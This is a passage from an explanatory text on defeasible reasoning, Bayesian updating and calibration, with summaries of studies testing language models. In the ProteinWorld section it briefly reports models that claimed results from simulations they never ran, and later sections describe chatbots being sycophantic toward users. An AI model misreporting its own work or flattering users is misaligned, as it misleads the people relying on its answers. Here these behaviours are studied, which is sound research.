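| Book a Boston hotel for Monday night | The customer has a meeting in Boston on Tuesday | |

When the planner receives the information about Los Angeles, the conclusion in the top row loses its only reason. The planner withdraws it, then the flight that was based on it, and then the taxi. The hotel stays because its reason still holds. If the customer then says that it was Palo Alto after all, the reasons are still on record, so the planner can restore the flight and the taxi without working them out again.

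The recorded reasons can be circular. Suppose a program believes that an office is open because the lights are on, and that the lights are on because the office is open. Each belief has a reason, but nothing else supports the pair. Doyle's system therefore requires every chain of reasons to have a starting point, which rules out circles. The records also help when a program reaches a contradiction. It can trace the contradiction back to the assumptions that produced it and give up one of those, instead of undoing its latest steps one at a time.

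Storing every reason takes memory, and people often remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten why they drew it. A system can instead keep each belief as long as it fits with the others, and change as few beliefs as possible when new information arrives. This uses less memory but is risky for the travel planner. It could keep a taxi to San Francisco airport in the plan for a customer who starts in Los Angeles, because the two don't strictly contradict each other.

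### Whether defeasible reasoning needs its own logic

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected to giving every statement a probability, partly because the information needed to choose the numbers is usually unavailable. Nobody has statistics on how often rowboats turn out to be unusable for each of the countless possible reasons, and a system doesn't need them to assume by default that a rowboat is usable.

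In the 1980s Peter Cheeseman, Judea Pearl and others defended probability by replying that conditional probability already allows new information to reverse a conclusion, because P(A | B and C) can be much lower than P(A | B). Pollock accepts this, though he rejects the view that degrees of justification are probabilities. The penguin and red light examples can be used to test both sides of the dispute.

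Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 birds can fly, and the other 50 include all 20 penguins. The probability that Tweety flies is 0.95 given that Tweety is a bird, and 0 given that Tweety is a bird and a penguin. These two figures don't contradict each other. The program doesn't need a separate rule to prefer more specific information, because it must always use everything it has learned about Tweety.

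Suppose the program learns that Tweety belongs to a dentist. There are no data on how many dentists' birds can fly. Default logic handles this easily. The default still applies, because nothing implies that a dentist's bird can't fly. A probabilistic program has to assume that the owner's profession makes no difference. That assumption is sensible, but the program has no evidence for it and must be able to drop it, so it works much like a default. In a Bayesian network, the designer makes such assumptions by leaving out arrows.

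In the red light example, suppose that 20 of 100 objects are red. In white light, 19 of the red objects look red, and so do 4 of the others, so the probability that an object that looks red is red is 19/23, or about 0.83. In red light, all 100 objects look red, so the probability is 20/100, or 0.2, the same as the prior. An undercutting defeater of this kind makes the evidence equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false, which returns the probability to its prior. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the conclusion and can push the probability below the prior.

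Probability can also represent doubt about whether a defeater is present. Suppose the light is equally likely to be white or red. Among 200 objects, half in each light, 123 look red and 39 of these are red, so the probability that an object that looks red is red is about 0.32. A default can't give an intermediate answer like this, because it either allows the program to assume that the light is normal or doesn't.

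The calculation works only if the program still has the original observation. If it had stored only the figure of 0.83 and treated the colour of the light as a separate piece of evidence, it would leave the figure unchanged, because the light's colour isn't evidence about the object by itself. The program has to reinterpret how the object looked. A Bayesian network can do this if it has arrows from both the object's colour and the light to how the object looks, the same arrangement that produces explaining away in the burglar alarm example. So a probabilistic agent also needs to keep track of what its conclusions depend on, and its designer must have anticipated that the light could matter.

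Pollock thinks the probabilistic approach fails because it needs too many probabilities. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he calculates that an agent with just 300 beliefs would need about 10^90 conditional probabilities, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. No agent could store a separate number for every combination. Bayesian networks avoid most of these numbers by assuming that most things don't directly affect each other, so the probabilistic approach depends heavily on such assumptions.

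Some defaults have little to do with what is probable. Antoniou's example is the presumption of innocence, which a court follows because presuming guilt could be disastrous, whether or not most defendants are innocent. A defender of probability would separate how likely the defendant is to be guilty from what the court should do. This seems the better approach for an agent, because it avoids combining likelihood and consequences in one number, as MYCIN did for *Pseudomonas*.

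Statements that an agent takes for granted temporarily are harder to represent with probabilities. Loui (1986), in *Real Rules of Inference*, observes that many statements in a knowledge base are beyond question while the program uses them but open to withdrawal later. A probability of 1 can't represent this because no further evidence can lower it, and 0.99 can't because it leaves the statement in question. Loui quotes Cheeseman's compromise of treating a claim as certain once it is "beyond reasonable doubt". But any fixed threshold short of certainty can make a program accept claims that contradict each other, as in the lottery paradox.

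A conclusion can also be defeated without new information since, as Pollock points out, an agent may notice a defeater only after reasoning further from the facts it already had. Standard probability theory does not model this further reasoning, because it assumes the agent has already worked out everything that follows from its evidence.

Probability therefore passes both tests, and gives more exact answers than default logic when the numbers are available. McCarthy and Hayes were right that they often aren't, and a default gives a usable answer without them. The argument for a separate logic is mainly practical, since probability can represent every change of mind in the two examples.

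### How strong an argument is

The defaults described so far treat all reasons as equally good, which causes problems even in simple cases. Suppose an object looks red at noon and blue at one o'clock. The first observation is a reason to think it is still red, because things tend to keep their colour, and the second is a reason to think it is now blue. If the two reasons are equally strong, the agent can't decide. Pollock solves this by letting the older reason weaken with time. If the object has a 99% chance of keeping its colour through any given minute, its chance of keeping it for an hour is 0.99^60, or about 0.55. The newer observation is stronger, so the agent concludes that the object has changed colour.

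Pollock gives each conclusion a degree of justification, but denies that it behaves like a probability. According to his weakest link principle, if nothing counts against an argument, it is as strong as its weakest premise or reason. Suppose an argument has premises with strengths of 0.99 and 0.9 and uses a reason with a strength of 0.95. Its conclusion has a degree of justification of 0.9. If the three strengths were independent probabilities and the conclusion needed all three, the result would be 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

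The gap grows with the number of premises. With a hundred independent premises at 0.99 each, Pollock's principle gives 0.99, but the probability that they are all true is only 0.37. Pollock considers the lower figure absurd, because an engineer will use a hundred separate measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock also imagines someone who counts 100 apples as they come out of a barrel and is justified to degree 0.95 in thinking that each one is an apple. If these degrees were independent probabilities, the chance that all 100 are apples would be 0.006, and the person could be at least 95% sure only that there are 91 or more.

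The apple example seems to support the other side. If one in twenty of the 100 judgements is wrong, about five of the objects aren't apples, and "there are 100 apples" is almost certainly false. This looks absurd only because nobody is that bad at recognising apples. If only one judgement in 100,000 were wrong, the probability that all 100 objects are apples would be 0.999. The engineer doesn't need every measurement to be exactly right, because a girder normally has a safety margin.

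Pollock is right that two claims' probabilities alone don't determine the probability that both are true. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. It is 0.81 if the claims are independent and 0.9 if they are always true or false together. The weakest link principle, which makes a conclusion as certain as its least certain premise, therefore always gives the highest figure the probabilities allow. This is reasonable when all the premises depend on one instrument that either works or doesn't. In other cases, an agent that treats the result as a probability will be overconfident.

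Pollock also denies that separate arguments for the same conclusion combine to give it more support. Suppose Brown tells you that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then Smith tells you the same. You would normally be more confident after hearing both, but Pollock attributes this to a single new argument, based on how often a claim is true when two people make it. In a community where people back each other up only when they are lying, Smith's report should make you *less* confident. When no such combined argument is available, Pollock uses the stronger argument and ignores the other. Defenders of probability can accept the point about Fredonia. It also applies to MYCIN's formula for combining two favourable rules, since no fixed formula can be right both for that community and for one where agreement makes a claim more likely to be true.

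In 1995 Pollock held that when two arguments conflict, the weaker one has no effect on the stronger. By 2001 Pollock thought that the weaker argument should reduce the stronger one's force, and proposed subtracting its strength. If the argument for rain has strength x and the argument against it has strength y, the degree of justification for rain is x − y, or 0 if y is at least as large as x. In a later chapter, Pollock writes that the 1995 proposal was incorrect and that the newer one "may be correct", but that OSCAR doesn't use it yet.

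### Contexts and the Cyc project

Every default relies on a background that nobody spells out, such as normal lighting or a complete timetable. McCarthy later proposed to make this background explicit by treating a context as an object that a program can reason about. The basic formula is

ist(c, p)

which means that the sentence p is true in the context c. Other rules then specify which sentences carry over from one context to another. For example, "things that look red are red" might be true in the context of a daylit office but not in that of a photographer's darkroom, where the lamp is red. "Things fall when you drop them" is true in both. A program that learns it is in a darkroom can switch contexts and withdraw all its conclusions about colour at once, without needing a separate exception for each object.

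The largest attempt to use contexts in this way is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Statements within a microtheory should be consistent, but different microtheories can contradict each other. For example, one about the real world can contain the statement that vampires do not exist, while one about a novel contains the statement that Dracula is a vampire.

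Cyc's builders at first gave statements numerical certainty factors, but later dropped them. Most of Cyc's statements are now true by default, and the program answers a question by collecting arguments for and against and comparing them. This has a clear advantage when many people contribute to the same knowledge base. With certainty factors, a statement that one person rated 0.97 would beat one that somebody else rated 0.96, even if neither meant anything by the difference. A user can also see what each argument relies on and object to a particular step.

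In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed abilities that a trustworthy AI system should have, including reasoning with contexts and with arguments for and against a conclusion. But a program that lists both sides still needs a rule for choosing between them, for example when a specific argument from a doubtful source conflicts with a general one from a good source. The arguments themselves also don't show how often the chosen side is right.

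## Changing a confidence when new evidence arrives

A defeater can overturn a conclusion, but most new evidence only makes it somewhat more or less likely. An agent with confidence numbers therefore needs a rule for how far to move them. The standard rule is conditionalisation. When you learn E and nothing else, your new probability for any claim H should be the one you already gave H on the assumption that E is true:

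P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

The robot at the door followed this rule when a sensor reading raised its confidence that the door was open from 0.5 to 0.667. The rule, conditionalisation, covers how an agent changes its probabilities after receiving evidence. People often call it "Bayes' rule", which is actually a theorem about the probabilities an agent holds at one time. A robot could agree that P(open | z) is 0.667, receive the reading z, and move to 0.8 without contradicting any theorem, so conditionalisation needs a separate argument.

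### All the evidence, including how it arrived

The words "and nothing else" matter because an agent should conditionalise on everything it has learned. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence. An agent can easily break it by forgetting how the evidence was selected.

In a guessing game, a player tries to work out a chatbot's rule about the numbers from 1 to 100. The rule is either "even numbers only" or "any number", and the player gives each a probability of 0.5. The player guesses "even numbers only", asks for five examples that fit the rule, and gets 8, 22, 40, 64 and 90. If the chatbot drew each example at random from the numbers that fit, five even numbers are 32 times as likely under the first rule as under the second. The player's probability for "even numbers only" should rise to 32/33, or about 0.97. But if the chatbot chose examples to match the guess, it would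 have given five even numbers under either rule, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this mechanism in conversations with sycophantic chatbots. Even a player who updates perfectly will become confident in a false rule if they mistake chosen examples for a random sample. They update on "these numbers fit the rule" when they have actually learned "the chatbot gave me these numbers after hearing my guess".

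A coding agent that suspects a particular file might search the error log only for lines that mention it. The agent will probably find some, whether or not the file is at fault. Before counting them as support, it should estimate how likely it was to find such lines if the file were not at fault.

### Cloth by candlelight

Conditionalising on evidence E gives E a permanent probability of 1. That is harmless if E is "the sensor returned this reading", but not if E is "the door is open".

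The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain, and illustrated it with a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the cloth looks green but might be blue or, less probably, violet. The shopkeeper also has an opinion about how well each colour sells:

| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before looking | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
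| Probability after looking | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of selling tomorrow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Jeffrey's rule keeps the bottom row fixed and averages it using the new probabilities for the colours:

P_new(sale) = 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42

Before the shopkeeper looked, the same calculation gave 0.56. If they had treated "green" as certain, the result would have been 0.40, and looking again in daylight could never have changed their mind about the colour. Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case in which one possibility gets a probability of 1.

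The rule works only if looking at the cloth doesn't change the bottom row. If tomorrow's customer will also choose by candlelight, the cloth's appearance in that light affects the sale directly, whatever its real colour, so the shopkeeper has to revise that row too.

Jeffrey's rule also doesn't supply the 0.70. If one look leaves the shopkeeper 0.7 confident that the cloth is green and a second leaves them at 0.4, they end at 0.4. In the opposite order, they end at 0.7. This is reasonable if each figure takes account of everything seen so far, but not if each describes a single look. In that case, the shopkeeper should record after each look how much more likely the cloth would be to look that way if it were green than if it were another colour, and multiply the odds of green by that ratio. The order then makes no difference.

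An image classifier's "0.7 green" partly reflects how common green was in its training images. An agent that treats this figure as evidence from the image alone, and combines it with its own prior, counts two priors, the classifier's and its own.

Evidence that might be mistaken should never get a probability of 1, and a hypothesis that might be true should never get 0. Even a small probability is enough for later evidence to raise it. If a robot gives a probability of 0.001 that a door is closed, and then gets ten independent readings that are each twice as likely if the door is closed as if it is open, the probability rises to slightly above 0.5.

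### Why an agent can't expect to become more confident

Before the robot takes its first reading, it can work out where each result would lead. The reading z has a probability of 0.45 and would raise the probability of "open" to 0.667. Any other reading has a probability of 0.55 and would lower it to 0.364. On average, the robot expects to end up at

0.45 × 0.667 + 0.55 × 0.364 = 0.5

which is where it started. This holds for any agent that plans to conditionalise. The average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each, equals its present probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

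A rational agent can sometimes predict the more likely direction of its next change of mind, so the common summary that it can't is slightly too strong. The robot knows that its confidence is more likely to fall than to rise, but the rise would be enough larger that the expected change is zero. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure that their keys are in a drawer can expect to be a little surer after looking, with a small chance of becoming much less sure.

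It follows that if finding something would raise your confidence, failing to find it must lower it. The chatbot's examples in the guessing game were always going to fit the player's guess, so they give the player no reason to become more confident.

### The argument from a sure loss

The best-known argument for conditionalising, which the philosopher David Lewis devised, extends the Dutch book argument to bets made at different times. Suppose the robot gives "open" a probability of 0.667 on the assumption of z, but plans to move to 0.8 if z appears. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer it two bets before the reading:

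- The bookmaker pays the robot 66.7 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the door is open. If z doesn't appear, they cancel the deal.
- The robot pays the bookmaker 4.5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if z appears.

Both prices are fair according to the robot's current probabilities. If z doesn't appear, the robot loses 4.5 cents. If z appears, it gains 5.5 cents on the second bet, but it now considers 80 cents a fair price for an "open" ticket, so the bookmaker sells it one. The payouts on the two "open" tickets cancel out, but the robot sold one for 66.7 cents and bought the other for 80 cents, so it loses 7.8 cents overall. If it planned to move to a figure below 0.667, the bookmaker could reverse both "open" trades and still sell it the ticket on z, so the robot is safe only if it plans to conditionalise.

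The earlier doubts about treating beliefs as prices also apply to this argument. It also works only if the agent has a plan for changing its beliefs and the bookmaker can discover that plan. An agent with no settled way of changing its mind can't be exploited like this, but that isn't a good reason to lack one.

Another argument for conditionalising concerns accuracy. Among 200 doors, the reading z occurs at 60 open doors and 30 closed ones. If the robot adopts a confidence of 0.667 that the door is open at each of these 90 doors, its squared errors add up to 20. If it adopts 0.8, they add up to 21.6, and any other figure also gives a total above 20. So even before it takes a reading, the robot expects conditionalising to make it more accurate than any rival plan. This seems the better argument for an engineer, who is more likely to care about errors than about hypothetical bets.

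### New hypotheses and limited computation

Both arguments assume that the agent has listed every hypothesis in advance. Suppose a coding agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a fault being in file A and 0.4 to it being in file B. The agent then realises that the fault might be in the machine's settings. Conditionalisation doesn't cover this case, because the agent had no earlier probability for the new hypothesis.

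One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else" from the beginning. But to update that probability, the agent must estimate how likely a test result would be if something else were true, which it cannot calculate for an explanation nobody has thought of. Another remedy is to give the new hypothesis a probability, say 0.2, and reduce those of A and B in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32. This preserves what the agent has learned about A relative to B, but the 0.2 is a guess. If a strange test result suggested the new hypothesis, the guess may already reflect that result, in which case the agent must not count it again.

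The most reliable method is to keep the original evidence and score every hypothesis against all of it whenever the list of hypotheses changes. Filbry and colleagues had language models do this in a version of Twenty Questions. After each answer, the models could add or drop candidate animals, and they then judged how well every candidate fitted all the answers so far. The researchers call this a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

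Computation is the other difficulty. An exact update needs the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and sometimes no formula gives it. An agent then has to approximate, for instance by simulating thousands of cases at random and counting the results. The arguments for conditionalising don't determine which approximation to use or how long to spend on it, but they do give a standard to measure it against. Researchers have recently begun to test language models against that standard.

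### Language models against an exact reasoner

Filbry and colleagues compared models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Besides Twenty Questions, they built ProteinWorld, an environment in which an agent must identify which of eight protein classes a sample belongs to. A language model invented the names of the classes, attributes and experiments, and the program set the probabilities at random, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each model received these probabilities and a prior, then chose six experiments one at a time, updating its probabilities for the classes after each. They did 40 runs in each environment.

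The researchers compared the model with the exact reasoner in two ways. They gave the exact reasoner the same experimental results as the model, to see what the model should have concluded. They also let the exact reasoner choose its own experiments, to see how much the model's errors had hurt its final result, since an agent with the wrong probabilities will also choose less useful experiments.

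By the end, the five models that answered without first reasoning in writing all gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the exact reasoner did. On Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final success was close to zero. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability.

Written reasoning closed most of the gap. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the three models that could reason came close to the exact probabilities, and one, Gemma 4 31B, matched the exact reasoner throughout. The three models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. They also repeatedly checked correct answers, for thousands of tokens. On Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

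In a harder version, no formula gave the probability of an experimental result. The models correctly concluded that they needed a simulation, but then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the exact reasoner.

These are strong results for calculation, but ProteinWorld gives the model every probability it needs. A coding agent has to estimate for itself how likely a test is to fail if a particular file is at fault. Twenty Questions is closer to that, but its exact reasoner used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. A model that consistently treated penguins as able to fly would therefore score no worse when its probabilities were compared with the exact reasoner's.

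### First answers and contrary advice

A model's own earlier answer can also distort an update. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The second model could agree, disagree or give no answer. The researchers also controlled whether the first model could see its original answer or only "xx" in its place.

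Researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the earlier answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose well above the correct level even though it had received no new information.

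The model seems to keep a visible answer because it takes the answer to be its own, not because it is simply copying it. In another experiment, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time. The tendency to keep the answer also disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model.

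The opposite error appeared when the advice disagreed. To see how far advice should move a model, take one that is 0.8 confident and hears from an adviser with 70% accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the correct new figure is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and if the adviser agrees, it is 0.90. With its own answer hidden, Gemma's response to supporting advice was almost exactly right on average, at 1.1 times the correct change. Its response to contrary advice was 2.6 times too large. An overreaction of that size in this example would take the model from 0.8 to 0.37, so it would switch to the other answer when it should have kept its own.

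On a question with two options, advice with 50% accuracy is worthless and should not change a model's confidence. The clearest sign of overreaction is that Gemma usually gave up its hidden answer after such advice if it had been less than about 0.77 confident.

The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's own, although, according to the prompt, both were trained on the same data. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma showed both biases. Kumaran and colleagues, who published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describe the two biases as competing mechanisms, which explains why users find models both stubborn and easily swayed. An agent that rereads its own notes is like the model that can see its answer, so it may help to have a separate model, or the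 same one without the earlier conclusion, review the evidence.

### Reasoning that leans towards its starting point

Because a rational agent's changes of mind should average out to zero, a researcher can look for bias without knowing the right answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, collected many pairs of confidence numbers, one from before a stretch of reasoning and one from after it. They then fitted a straight line:

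change in confidence = M × starting confidence + constant

For a rational agent, M should be about 0. A positive M means that high confidences tend to rise relative to low ones, so reasoning strengthens whatever the model thought at the start. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. With an M of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains on average 0.04 more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.5.

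The study tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. M averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically hardly helped, as the overall average was 0.072 with them and 0.075 without them.

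When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, M was negative in 12 of 18 combinations and never differed significantly from zero. This may be because one side has to argue against the starting view. Debate did not prevent entrenchment in the paper decisions, though.

Another model, GPT-4o, produced the confidence numbers by rating how confident each step of the reasoning sounded. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. But a model's early steps might sound more cautious than its actual opinion, which becomes clear only in later steps. Its apparent confidence would then move away from the middle, and M would be positive even if its opinion never changed. If so, the movement should do no harm. In the forecasting tests, however, combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, which favours He and colleagues' interpretation.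 They did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

A simpler test is to ask the same question repeatedly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B write a series of answers to one multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers kept in its context. It received no new information, so its average probabilities should have stayed constant. Instead they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt began with five answers that the model had given separately, most of the drift disappeared. The first number a model gives may therefore be an unstable starting point, which would make later changes harder to interpret.

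### Learning the facts but not using them

Evidence often arrives over a long conversation. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, reading their probabilities directly from the answer tokens. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 coin tosses one at a time and predicted the next. Small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%. Larger models told the coins apart better, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues had also found that models can give the same tosses very different weight depending on how the prompt presents them.

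In another task, the model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. It had to infer the type and predict the user's rating for another film. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the exact ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum:

| Model | Type of user | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
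| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The largest models were best at identifying the type of user but among the worst at predicting the rating. The models' predictions were bound to differ somewhat from the exact calculation, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the calculation used the full spread of ratings. But this doesn't explain why larger models were worse at predicting ratings. They may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with the coins.

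The models showed a similar tendency towards extremes in medical cases. Even when simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classified between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. The task was to judge how urgent each case was, although treating an urgent case as an emergency may be a sensible precaution when deciding what to do.

These models answered without reasoning first, so their results fit what Filbry and colleagues found in newer models under the same restriction. The results don't show how well a current model would do if it could write out the calculation.

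### The order of the evidence

An agent that conditionalises should reach the same final confidence whatever the order of the evidence, as with the robot's two sensor readings. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested this with trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Models acted as the court and received the evidence in three instalments, either starting with the evidence most favourable to the prosecution or in the reverse order.

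The models convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first, including when they were instructed to update by Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a primacy bias, in which a model discounts later evidence that conflicts with its first impression. Only verdicts reached after all three instalments can show an effect of order, because only then has the model seen the same evidence in both versions. After the first instalment, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when it had seen the prosecution's strongest evidence and in 22% when it had seen the defence's. This gap doesn't measure the bias, because verdicts based on such different evidence should differ.

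Training may reduce such effects, at least in a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. Shuffling those choices did not significantly change how often the trained models agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant.

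The kind of training mattered more. A model trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, while a model trained on the flights users actually preferred agreed with it only 69%. This is surprising because the assistant is sometimes wrong and the users' choices are always right. A likely reason is that after one or two choices, the right answer often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. The assistant's recommendation shows what the evidence supports so far, which is what the model needs to learn.

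### What a user's disagreement is worth

Suppose a model is 0.9 confident in one of two answers, and the user replies, "I think it's the other one." The reply is evidence, and its strength depends on how often users object to wrong answers compared with right ones. If they object to 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the model is wrong. The odds in favour of its answer fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model should lower its confidence to 0.75 but keep its answer.

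The same figures imply that if the user doesn't object, the model's confidence should rise slightly, to 0.93. If the user repeats the objection without giving a reason, its confidence should hardly change further, because someone who has objected once will probably insist whether or not they are right. A reason can justify a larger change, since the model can evaluate it separately. So can an objection about something the user knows better than the model, such as their own symptoms or how their company uses a program.

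A change of answer after an objection is therefore not enough to show that a model is sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by asking for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. It counts any extra movement towards the opinion when it comes from the user as sycophancy. Several models showed this extra movement in tasks such as predicting how a conversation will end and judging whether an action is moral. It usually made updates worse in models that already overreacted to evidence, but sometimes happened to bring models that reacted too little closer to the correct probability. The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third party, which is reasonable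 for these tasks but not for questions about the user's own life.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much sycophancy isn't an attempt to please the user. They gave four recent models factual questions with a suggested wrong answer and varied who suggested it. Users had slightly more influence than a neutral third party, but experts, reference works and software tools had much more. Telling a model that only a grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference. This counts against the idea that the models knew the right answer and agreed with the wrong one out of politeness.

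Samanta and colleagues found a stronger effect of conversation. The models they tested judged personal disputes from Reddit, either by reading the facts in instalments or by discussing them with a simulated poster. In the discussions, the models were less inclined to blame the poster, especially early on. The models were older and the questions were moral, so both findings may be right.

The hardest problem is making models defer less to users without making them ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often two Claude models adopted a suggestion that conflicted with their first answer. Half of the suggestions were correct.

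| | From the user | From a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus was almost as resistant to a trustworthy source as to a user's unsupported opinion, while Sonnet accepted nearly anything. Opus would therefore look far better than Sonnet on a test that measured only sycophancy. A model that weighed evidence well would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and neither model is close to that pattern.

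Instructions against sycophancy lowered both figures, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. In models with public weights, the researchers then removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Removing them also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours share some mechanisms. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model should therefore check that it still accepts corrections from reliable sources.

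## Whether stated confidence matches how often a system is right

A model can adjust to new evidence by exactly the right amount and still report the wrong confidence if its initial estimate was wrong. The direct check is to compare its stated confidence with how often it is right across many answers. A system is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and so on. The same test applies to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

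A single answer can't show whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, because claims made with 80% confidence should sometimes be false. The comparison requires many answers, and it works for any confidence number, whether that number comes from a model's token probabilities, its own words or the agreement between its repeated answers.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

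ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence for 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It states 60% for the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

Researchers subtract the overall accuracy from the average confidence to find out whether the numbers are too high or too low, which the ECE doesn't show. Here the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 74%, so the system is overconfident by 7 points overall. Its underconfidence in the lower bin cancels part of its overconfidence in the upper one. If all 100 answers had been in one bin, the ECE would also have been 0.07, so the ECE depends on the choice of bins.

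### Scoring each answer

Scoring rules need no bins, because they give each answer its own penalty. Let q be the stated confidence. The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The table compares two ways of reporting confidence for a system that is right 82% of the time:

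| | Always states 98% | Always states 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, right answer | 0.0004 | 0.032 |
| Brier penalty, wrong answer | 0.960 | 0.672 |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.173** | **0.148** |
| Log penalty, right answer | 0.020 | 0.198 |
| Log penalty, wrong answer | 3.912 | 1.715 |
| **Average log loss** | **0.721** | **0.471** |

Stating 82% costs slightly more on each right answer but saves much more on each wrong one.

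Both rules are proper, which means that a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual degree of belief. If the probability of being right is p and the system reports q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. In the example, stating 98% adds 0.16², or about 0.026.

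Some rules that look reasonable aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), a system that is right 82% of the time would average a penalty of 0.295 by stating 82% and only 0.18 by stating 100%, so training with this rule would reward false certainty.

The two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and log loss, differ most near certainty. If the system raised its stated confidence from 98% to 99.9%, its Brier score would rise only from 0.173 to 0.180, but its log loss would rise from 0.721 to 1.244. At 100%, a single wrong answer makes the log loss infinite. Such a severe penalty suits tests of an agent that might do something irreversible when it is certain, but it also means that one mistake in the answer key can ruin the score.

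### Calibrated but uninformative

The system that always states 82% has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use its numbers to decide which answers to check. Suppose another system also gets 82 out of 100 right. It states 95% for 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 30% for the other 20, of which 6 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.080, compared with 0.148 for the first system. A user who checks only the 20 answers given at 30% will find 14 of the 18 mistakes.

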